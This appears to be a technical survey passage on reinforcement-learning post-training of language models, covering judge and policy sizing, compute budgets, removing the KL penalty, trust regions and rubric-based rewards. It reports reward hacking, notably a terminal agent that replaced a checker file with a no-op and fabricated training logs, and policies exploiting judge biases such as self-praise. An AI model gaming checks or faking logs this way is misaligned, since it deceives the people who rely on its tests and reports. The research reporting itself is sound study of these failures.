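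### How far to trust the gold ratings

No person rated any of the policies' stories. The gold judge was trained on votes on human-written stories, and its 79% agreement with those votes doesn't show that it can rate the output of a heavily optimized policy. With the 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. A human reader who saw several of them would probably have rated them lower than the gold judge did, since it compared stories in pairs.

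Raychev and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare the peak stories of policies trained with each judge type. It chose the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive.

| Judge size | Answer-only win rate implied by the gold ratings | Second judge's result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5% to 57.8% |
| 14B | 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0% to 75.8% |

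In both rows, the rate implied by the gold ratings is above the interval. The second judge's verdicts therefore don't settle which judge type is better, but they give good reason to doubt that the answer-only lead is as large as the gold ratings suggest. The second judge also belongs to the Qwen3 family and gave only one verdict per pair, so it is a poor substitute for human readers.

The audit did not compare judges of different sizes. The finding that larger judges train better policies therefore rests on the gold judge alone.

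### Parameters and compute

At a total of 12 billion parameters, a developer could train an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, or the reverse. The larger policy got a higher gold rating when the judges were answer-only (1645 compared with 1513), but the smaller policy with the larger judge got a higher one when the judges used reasoning (1488 compared with 1402).

The two options have the same number of parameters but need different amounts of compute. By a common approximation, a network uses 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter to process or generate a token, and 6 to train on one. Suppose the policy has P billion parameters, the judge has R billion, and each response is 1,000 tokens long. If we ignore the prompt's tokens, one step of online DPO needs the following compute, in trillions of FLOPs per prompt.

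- The policy writes two responses, for 4P.
- The reference policy, which has as many parameters as the policy, computes their probabilities, for another 4P.
- The policy learns from both responses, for 12P.
- The judge reads both responses twice, once in each order, for 8R.

The total is 20P + 8R, so in this setup each policy parameter requires two and a half times as much compute as each parameter in an answer-only judge. The next table applies the formula to four of the answer-only configurations.

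| Policy | Judge | Total parameters | Trillion FLOPs per prompt | Gold rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 8B | 112 | 1467 |
| 4B | 8B | 12B | 144 | 1513 |
| 4B | 14B | 18B | 192 | 1630 |
| 8B | 4B | 12B | 192 | 1645 |

At 12 billion parameters, the configuration with the larger policy used a third more compute, which may explain part of its lead. The configurations in the last two rows are a fairer comparison because their estimated compute is the same, and their ratings differ by only 15 Elo. For a developer who plans to serve many users, the smaller policy would then be the better choice, because the reward model is needed only during training while the policy runs on every request.

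If a reasoning judge writes 1,000 tokens before each verdict, its share of the compute rises from 8R to 12R. The 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge then needs 208 trillion FLOPs per prompt, while the 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge needs 176 trillion. With reasoning judges, the pairing with the larger judge gave a better result for less compute.

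The compute a judge needs also depends on how a developer uses it. A judge that scores each response once processes half as much text as in the formula. One that checks a response against seven or eight criteria separately processes it seven or eight times, as in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

FLOPs also predict training time poorly. Generating a response is slow because a network produces tokens one at a time, while it can read a whole response at once. In the 2024 PPO experiments, generation took more than 95% of the training time, although by the approximation above it uses fewer FLOPs than learning. For the same reason, a judge that generates text is much slower than one that only reads.

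In the rubric experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts used 24.98 hours of judging time, while the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with a classifier used 2.33. This 91% reduction in judging time shortened the complete run by only 21%, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because many judging calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took the same time. Labeling the 500 responses used to train the smaller judge's classifier cost only about $2.43.

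However, parallel judging needs more hardware. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on four machines with eight GPUs each and ran the reasoning judge on another four. Half of the GPUs therefore ran only the judge during a run of about 120 hours.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held the total compute roughly constant and varied how they spent it. They trained Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and updating only a small set of added parameters. They divided the budget into three parts:

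total compute = writing responses + updating the policy + evaluating rewards

Under a fixed budget, a larger policy gets less training. At one setting, the smallest policy received 100 updates, the middle one 50 and the largest 21.

For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the runs that earned the most reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates when a simple rule computed the reward. They spent about 44% when the reward came from a 7-billion-parameter *process reward model*, which scores the steps of a solution. The share fell mostly because running the reward model adds to the total compute, so the drop is weak evidence that a policy needs less learning when the feedback is richer.

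Suppose learning from a token costs three times as much per parameter as writing it, and apply the factor of 0.85 that Wilhelm and Kao use for partial updates. If the policy learns from every token it writes, the costs per token are proportional to

writing: 3

updating: 3 × 3 × 0.85 = 7.65

process reward model: 7

Updates then make up 72% of the total (7.65/10.65) without the process reward model and 43% (7.65/17.65) with it. Wilhelm and Kao likewise warn against concluding that process reward models reduce the need for learning.

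The process reward model took more compute than a simple check of the final answer but made little difference to the results. The best policy trained with the reward model solved 71.4% of 500 test problems, and the best one trained with the check solved 70.8%, a difference of three problems. These tasks had known answers, so the check was already a good reward. On tasks without known answers, a reward model could help far more.

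The best division also depended on the measure of success. Accuracy on final answers was usually highest in the runs with the most updates, while scores from a judge of the solution steps were highest at a middle setting. Wilhelm and Kao fitted formulas that predicted reward from the share of compute spent on updates, but none predicted held-out runs as well as a constant did. They did not vary the size of the process reward model, so the study doesn't show how large a reward model should be.

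### Whether any rule follows

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the ratings from their 16 runs, and it explained 95% of the variation. In this fit, doubling the policy's parameters added 176 Elo with answer-only judges, and doubling the judge's added 136. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116 Elo.

If the answer-only figures held everywhere, a developer should divide compute between the policy and judge in the ratio 176 to 136, or about 56% for the policy and 44% for the judge. This split would hold however much compute each parameter uses in either network because, for each network, a given percentage increase in size would bring the same gain at any scale. At 192 trillion FLOPs per prompt, the policy would have about 5.4 billion parameters and the judge about 10.5 billion.

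The fit is not accurate enough to guide compute allocation, and the paper that reports it says it is not a rule for doing so. It predicts that an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge will beat a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge by 40 Elo, but the lead was 132. It predicts that a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge will beat an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge by 70, but it lost by 15. For reasoning judges at 12 billion total parameters, it predicts a small lead for the larger policy, but the larger judge won by 86. The fit explains the large differences between small and large models well, but developers usually have to choose between configurations that are close.

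The experiment also never enlarged both the policy and the judge beyond 4 billion parameters in the same run, so nobody knows whether an 8-billion-parameter policy would gain more or less from a 14-billion-parameter judge than the 4-billion-parameter policy did. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320. A larger policy may therefore need a better judge, an earlier stop or both.

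The evidence supports tuning β before moving to a larger judge, because tuning needs only some short runs and changes how much a larger judge appears to help. There is no reason to limit the judge to the policy's size, but a larger one won't necessarily help, since in some experiments it didn't.

Part of the budget should also go to fresh human ratings of the policy's responses during training. These ratings help identify when to stop, and stopping at the right time can help as much as using a larger reward model.

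## What happened when reasoning models dropped the KL penalty

The advice to tune β has a large exception. Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, have set β to zero, removing the KL penalty. Most of their runs still produced better models, but this may not mean that optimizers need little restraint, because the penalty had several functions and removing it affected each differently.

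The KL penalty guards against errors in the reward, keeps the policy's responses diverse and protects skills that the current training doesn't test, such as conversation when the model is training on mathematics. It also helps keep training stable, because a policy that changes too fast can collapse, meaning its reward falls sharply and doesn't recover.

### From a drift budget to no penalty

The first project to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, used a controller that adjusted β to reach a target KL, as Lambert describes in *Lecture 10*. After each step, the controller computed how far the actual KL was above or below the target as a fraction of the target, capped that fraction at 0.2 in either direction, and changed β by a tenth of it. For example, if KL was 50% too high, β rose by 2%. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same KL. Later developers mostly switched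 to a small fixed β.

Long reasoning made this kind of penalty hard to use because the total grows with the number of tokens. Suppose a policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.05. Over a 500-token answer, the drift adds up to 5 nats and lowers the reward by 0.25. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it adds up to 100 nats and lowers the reward by 5, which is five times the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. GRPO avoids this by averaging the penalty over tokens in the loss instead of subtracting the total from the reward. DeepSeek-R1, which made this style of training popular, was trained with a β of only 0.001, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

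Two papers from early 2025 gave different reasons for removing the KL penalty. *DAPO*, which describes a GRPO variant, argued that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, while a model learning long reasoning has to move a long way. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced another variant, Dr. GRPO, argued that, unlike a reward model, a rule that checks the answer stays reliable however far the policy moves.

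Dr. GRPO's developers also noted that dropping the penalty saves memory and compute. By the approximation in the previous section, running the reference policy takes about a fifth of the FLOPs when a simple rule computes the reward. The memory savings can matter more. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so keeping a second copy as the reference would take 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per parameter.

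The practice spread quickly. The Allen Institute for AI left the penalty out of *Olmo 3* (2025) and reported no overoptimization or instability as a result. Z.ai removed it from GLM-5 in February 2026, and Lambert quotes the developers as saying this was "to accelerate RL improvement". He adds that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Public logs from one run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 without a penalty show reward climbing over about a million attempts while KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy.

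Training a good model without a KL penalty shows that a run can succeed without one, but not that the penalty would have made the model worse. Testing that requires two runs that differ only in the penalty coefficient β, and few developers publish such comparisons.

### When the check is wrong

The Dr. GRPO argument doesn't apply to tasks where bad work can pass a weak test, and developers now train many agents on such tasks.

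In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues, including Lambert (2026), trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They generated about 14,600 tasks with a language model, gave each one a program to check the result, and trained with no KL penalty (β = 0). The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult terminal tasks, rose from 16.1% to 28.8%.

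A light check of the trained model's attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark found reward hacking that the starting model had not shown. On one task, the model replaced a file in the checker with one that did nothing in two attempts. On another, it was supposed to train an image classifier but instead wrote a fake program and made up the training logs. All these attempts scored zero, so they didn't inflate the result.

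In a later version of the paper, a stronger language model audited the generated tasks and judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% gave away the answer in the agent's starting files. The team repaired the tasks it could and retrained. The new model still tried to cheat in two clear cases, again without scoring. In one, it described its solution as cheating before submitting it.

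Ivison and colleagues did not count such attempts in a run with a KL penalty, so nobody knows whether a penalty would have reduced them. The formula for binary rewards gives little reason to expect a large reduction, because the penalized optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of honest to dishonest passes, as in the 95-to-5 example. Repairing the checks was probably the better use of effort. But the audit undermines the argument that a checkable reward makes the penalty unnecessary, because most of these checks were initially unreliable.

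### Why long tasks collapse

Stability was a bigger problem for the terminal agents, whose training often collapsed after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues tried a small KL penalty, which made the collapses less severe but also lowered reward, so they left it out of their final recipe. They don't report the β they tried or the resulting rewards, so readers can't judge whether the milder collapses were worth the lost reward.

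Another problem with the penalty is that it limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, whereas these collapses seem to come from a gap between the policy that generates the samples and the policy that learns from them. Developers usually generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Generation and training also run at the same time, so in this project a sample could be up to four updates old when the policy learned from it. In pilot experiments, instability did not appear in tasks with fewer than 5 turns and increased after 10, and many terminal tasks take more than 20.

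*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) supports this diagnosis with small networks trained from scratch, which have no starting model worth preserving. When the reward arrived only at the end of a sequence, GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed, and its error rose during training. Adding a penalty with β = 0.04 stabilized GRPO, but that penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the samples rather than from the initial model.

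### A trust region, step by step

A *trust region* is a limit on how far the policy can move from the sampling policy. PPO's clipping is the best-known approximation to one. Qi, Zhou and colleagues introduced a newer version, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), in 2026, and Ivison and colleagues used it for the terminal agents. For a response that earned an above-average reward, DPPO works as follows.

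1. The generating software writes the response and records the probability p that it gave to each token it chose.
2. The training software computes the probability q that the current policy gives to the same token.
3. PPO would now divide q by p. DPPO instead takes the difference between them, q − p.
4. If q is already more than 0.1 above p, DPPO drops that token from the update, so the policy gets no further push towards it.
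5. The policy learns from the remaining tokens, and later samples come with newly recorded probabilities.

The size of the difference equals the total variation distance between the two policies if all tokens except the chosen one count together as a single alternative. The next table applies this rule and PPO's usual ratio limit of 1.2 to three invented tokens.

| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | PPO | Difference | DPPO |
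|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 4.0 | Stops | 0.003 | Continues |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.17 | Continues | 0.05 | Continues |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.15 | Continues | 0.12 | Stops |

PPO's rule reacts to the first token, where the policy has hardly changed, but not to the third, where it has changed most. Rounding differences between the two pieces of software can easily produce a large ratio for a rare token, so ratio clipping discards useful information. It also lets through large changes to common tokens. In the terminal experiments, DPPO limited the collapse that occurred with GRPO but did not end the instability. The team also used higher numerical precision in the model's last layer and 32 attempts per prompt instead of 8.

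GLM-5 uses its own version, called IcePop, and the Kimi models use another, which sets an interval for the logarithm of the ratio. According to Lambert, both mask the gradients of tokens on which the two policies disagree too much.

Masking a token only stops training from pushing its probability further, while a penalty on distance from the sampling policy can also pull the probability back. *KLip-PPO* (2026) shows that such a penalty discards no tokens. It changes a token's advantage from A to A + β/w, where w is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Suppose A is −1 and β is 0.1. At w = 0.5, the effective advantage is −0.8, so training still lowers the token's probability. At w = 0.05, it is +1, so training raises the probability again.

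Neither limits how far the policy can move over many updates. If each round of sampling lets a response's probability grow by a factor of 1.2, then 50 rounds let it grow by a factor of about 9,100, enough to take the response from one attempt in 10,000 to nine in ten. A trust region can prevent sudden collapse, but it does little to stop the policy from slowly learning an exploit or losing an old skill.

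### Entropy and early stagnation

GRPO needs some attempts at a problem to do better than others, so a policy that always tries the same solution learns little. Researchers use *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next token, to track how varied its attempts are.

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) measured how a KL penalty affected entropy when they trained models to turn questions into database queries. The reward came mainly from running each query and comparing its output with the correct output. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 twice, once with no penalty and once with a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

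| | No penalty | Decaying penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Entropy after the decline | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Progress | Stalled as entropy collapsed within 40 steps | Continued past step 100 |
| Accuracy with one answer per question | | 2.09 points higher |
| Accuracy with a vote over 16 answers | | 1.96 points higher |

If the figures are in nats, an entropy of 0.40 corresponds to choosing among about 1.5 equally likely tokens at each step, and 0.10 to choosing among about 1.1. So a very small penalty had a visible effect. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the difference in entropy, because 2.09 points on a test set of 1,534 questions is about 32 questions, and the comparison uses a single pair of runs. The run also made only one pass over each batch of samples, so the policy had barely changed from the one that generated them, and clipping had little to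 limit. The KL penalty may therefore have mattered more than it does in other recipes.

At 31 billion parameters, entropy started at 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 despite the decaying penalty. Training the large model directly raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 73.7%, but the share of questions it got right at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 76.9% to 77.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to hard questions raised that share to 81.3%, and the reinforcement learning that followed preserved it. A penalty can slow the loss of variety, but the worked solutions did far more to widen the range of questions the model could solve.

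DAPO also reported a fall in entropy, and changed the clipping instead of restoring the penalty. It raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise slightly more, and discarded any prompt on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. Kakkar and colleagues used both measures alongside their penalty.

### Too weak or too strong

The *ARMOR* experiments suggest that a KL penalty may only delay a fall in accuracy. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until just before its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, began to fall. They then continued training from that checkpoint with different penalties, using the checkpoint as the reference policy. Without a penalty, accuracy fell at once. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. At β = 1.0, it stayed stable but stopped improving.

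This failure is closer to overfitting than to overoptimization, the name it was given. The check graded answers the same way on training and test problems, and the policy kept improving on the training problems while getting worse on the test problems. A more accurate reward would not have helped.

A hypothetical case shows why no value of β worked well. Suppose the reference policy uses four methods equally often. Method A solves 90% of the training problems and the other three each solve 70%, but A does worse on new problems. With 1 point per correct answer, the formula for the optimum multiplies A's share by exp(0.2/β) relative to the others.

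| β | Share of method A | KL from policy to reference | KL from reference to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 1.39 | 13.6 |

At β = 1.0 the policy barely learns which method is better, and it would be just as slow to adopt a method that really was better. At β = 0.01 it stops using the other three methods.

The last two columns show a further weakness. The penalty uses the *reverse* KL, from policy to reference, which averages over what the policy writes. Dropping three of four methods can never raise it by more than ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because the policy still writes things that the reference would have written. The *forward* KL, from reference to policy, averages over what the reference would write, so it grows without limit as the policy abandons methods. Huang, Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their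 trained models, where raising β cut the reverse KL drastically but the forward KL shrank much more slowly.

They replaced the penalty with correct solutions from the reference policy. For each problem, they add one such solution to the group from which the policy learns, so that training keeps reinforcing methods it might otherwise drop. They also changed the clipping so that the policy can move further towards tokens that are likely under the reference policy. For example, with equal weight on both policies, a token with a probability of 10% under the sampling policy and 40% under the reference can rise to 20% before it is clipped, instead of 12%. They report that accuracy on new problems then kept rising. The method still uses a reference policy to restrain training, but it does so through the training data and needs a way to identify correct solutions.

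### What happens to earlier skills

Dymetman warns that training without a penalty opens the door to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones.

Reinforcement learning has some built-in protection against this because the policy learns only from responses it already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would never have written. Lambert cites a visual navigation experiment in which training used compass directions and the test used left and right. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

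In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that among policies that did equally well on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from the starting model and forgotten less. The KL between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In a further comparison, training on the policy's own samples accounted for all of reinforcement learning's advantage.

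This result can also support keeping a penalty, although people often cite it to explain why the penalty is unnecessary. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and doesn't compare runs with and without a penalty. If forgetting follows drift so closely, a run that drifts far enough will forget, whatever method caused the drift. The Tülu 3 runs from 2024 are consistent with this, since weakening the penalty led to more drift and usually to a lower average across other evaluations.

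However, the usual penalty may also be poorly suited to limiting forgetting. *RL's Razor* measured forward KL, from the starting model to the trained one, and a higher β did little to reduce forward KL in the *ARMOR* experiments. Those experiments did not measure forgetting, and their reference was a partly trained checkpoint, so the link is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to monitor forward KL during training, even without a penalty.

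The terminal agent shows that β = 0 need not cause obvious damage. After training, its score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems, which it worked on using the terminal. Both tests are close to what the training rewarded. Ivison and colleagues did not report whether the model got worse at conversation or at refusing harmful requests, where forgetting would be easier to miss.

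### Moving the reference policy

Some developers have kept the penalty but changed the reference model it measures distance from. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. With a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the policy improves, until it cancels most of the benefit of further learning. The NVIDIA team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer. They argued that much of the evidence for dropping the penalty came from models that had never been fine-tuned, whereas theirs could already reason and was worth staying close to.

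The *ARMOR* experiments support moving the reference. When Huang, Wu and colleagues penalized distance from the original base model, performance deteriorated rapidly. Penalizing distance from the best checkpoint instead delayed the decline but did not prevent it. *ARMOR* and *ProRL* differ in too many ways to say why only *ProRL* kept improving with a penalty, but its broader mix of tasks would have made it harder for the policy to gain reward from a narrow set of methods.

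If the reference model is reset during training, the KL penalty no longer limits the policy's total distance from the starting model. It acts more like a loose trust region that covers hundreds of updates instead of one. If a reset comes after the policy has begun to exploit the reward, the penalty will then keep the policy close to a model that already exploits it, so developers need to check quality at each reset with a measure that doesn't depend on the training reward.

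DeepSeek's developers vary the strength of the penalty by domain. According to their report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), different domains benefit from different strengths, and a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. This fits the argument from Dr. GRPO, because mathematics has some of the most reliable checks. It also suggests that a single β is a poor compromise when a training run mixes tasks that need a strong penalty with tasks that don't.

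### Restraint in another form

Developers who dropped the KL penalty from their reasoning models still restrained the optimizer in other ways. They clipped or masked updates and trained on recent samples, and some filtered the prompts or stopped at the best checkpoint. In the terminal project, for example, the team tested the model every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate benchmark, which limits the damage from a late collapse. These methods were better suited to keeping training stable than the KL penalty was.

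Developers could let a policy move further without exploiting reward errors in large part because the reward stayed accurate as the policy moved, as those who favour better rewards would predict. It is less clear whether diversity and earlier skills are safe without the penalty. On-policy training partly protects both, but the database and *ARMOR* experiments show that a policy can still narrow too quickly even when the reward is accurate.

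None of this justifies removing every limit on how far the policy drifts from its starting point when the reward is a learned model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gold reward peaked and then fell despite PPO's clipping, so developers can't use a trust region around the sampling policy to decide when to stop training.

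## Whether rubric-based rewards escape the problem

When no program can check a response, as with medical advice or a scientific explanation, many developers now use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for a particular prompt. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula turns those judgments into a score.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. A rubric for grading the response might list three things it should do and one it should not.

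| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests another painkiller | 2 | No | 0 |
| Tells the user to stop taking the tablets | −5 | No | 5 |

A response earns the weight of a positive criterion by meeting it, and the weight of a negative criterion (without the minus sign) by avoiding what it describes. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available, here 13/15, or 0.87. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use this formula with GRPO in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

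*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) aimed to extend reinforcement learning from tasks with checkable answers to open-ended ones. A language model is given the question and a reference answer, and writes essential, important and optional criteria, along with common pitfalls. The hope is that a judge can answer several narrow questions more reliably than one about overall quality. A developer can also read and correct a rubric, which is hardly possible with a reward model's parameters. Rubrics can help even when the answer is known. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize unsound steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

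However, the judge can get a verdict wrong. A response that only warns that "some painkillers affect blood pressure" does not meet the first criterion above, but a lenient judge may give it the 5 points. The rubric can also leave out something important. A response that satisfies the whole rubric and adds that ibuprofen is safe at any dose scores a perfect 1.0, because no criterion covers the dose.

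### How much a stronger judge helps

Mahmoud and colleagues studied these two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's score came from the judge's verdicts.

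Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of both. Every 25 steps during training, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. The table gives the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
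|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the policy mostly learned to earn undeserved credit late in training. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

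The judges wrongly gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, when they inferred a claim it never made, or when it covered a related topic instead of the exact point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so the stronger judge made each kind less often but still made all of them.

The team also found a way to decide when to stop training without consulting the panel. They sampled the policy's answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until close to the end. The measure therefore gives conservative optimization a stopping point that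 does not require a gold reward, which it usually lacks. But because the measure tracks the panel's rubric score, it cannot detect that something is missing from the rubric.

### Biases planted in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known bias at a time. They added 0.5 points to the judge's rubric score whenever a response contained one of four features: particular words, a set format, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on both instruction-following and health tasks, making eight combinations.

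The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. The odds ratio in the table compares how common a feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor ones.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
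|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise took the longest to emerge, probably because it was more common in poor responses, so training for quality initially discouraged it. It still did the most damage on the health task, where the policy trained with this bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. A judge can therefore look reliable for 400 steps and still make the policy worse in a longer run.

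Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation without knowing which bias they had planted. It compares early and late responses, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that checked each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. The agent only detects exploitation, and detection would probably be harder with a real judge that has several weaker biases. But a developer can use even a rough estimate of when exploitation began to choose which checkpoint to return to.

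### What a rubric leaves out

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly still rewards only what the rubric covers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

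The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking whether claims were true or whether the response avoided something undesirable. The policy could therefore earn more reward by writing longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Such faults are harder to list in advance than the facts an answer needs.

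A stronger judge reduced this harm but did not prevent it. Overall quality on medical questions fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. On science questions, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. No humans compared the responses, and each setting had only one training run. However, language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the untrained policy's shorter ones.

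Such gaps are evidently common in rubrics written by language models, but it is hard to say how common. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested generated rubrics against answers designed to exploit them. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, the exploits succeeded at least 36% of the time whichever model wrote the rubrics. But the measured rate can depend heavily on how the benchmark confirms an exploit. For one model's rubrics, changing only that method moved the rate from 33.3% to 75.6%.

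### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in rubrics before a policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, works on one prompt's rubric at a time.

1. An attacker, which is a language model, writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge confirms that the response earns full reward, and a separate model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
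3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method keeps the new version if the defective response now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to a response that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

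The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual response. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

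Static accuracy predicts training results poorly, so actual training results matter more. The team trained three policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. The next table gives win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following.

| Policy | Before training | Unrepaired rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
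|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The correction makes it less likely that the policies won by padding their answers, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this only indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. An attacker that makes a few attempts per prompt also searches far less than a policy does over hundreds of training steps.

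### Credit for empty assurances

Fan and Yoon (2026) found in *MetaRubric* that a judge may give *vacuous credit*, meaning credit for content that is entirely absent. In one case, the rubric required the response to ask where the patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

To measure this, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When only general statements were deleted, the judges still gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the content that met the criterion therefore reduced credit, but much less than it should have.

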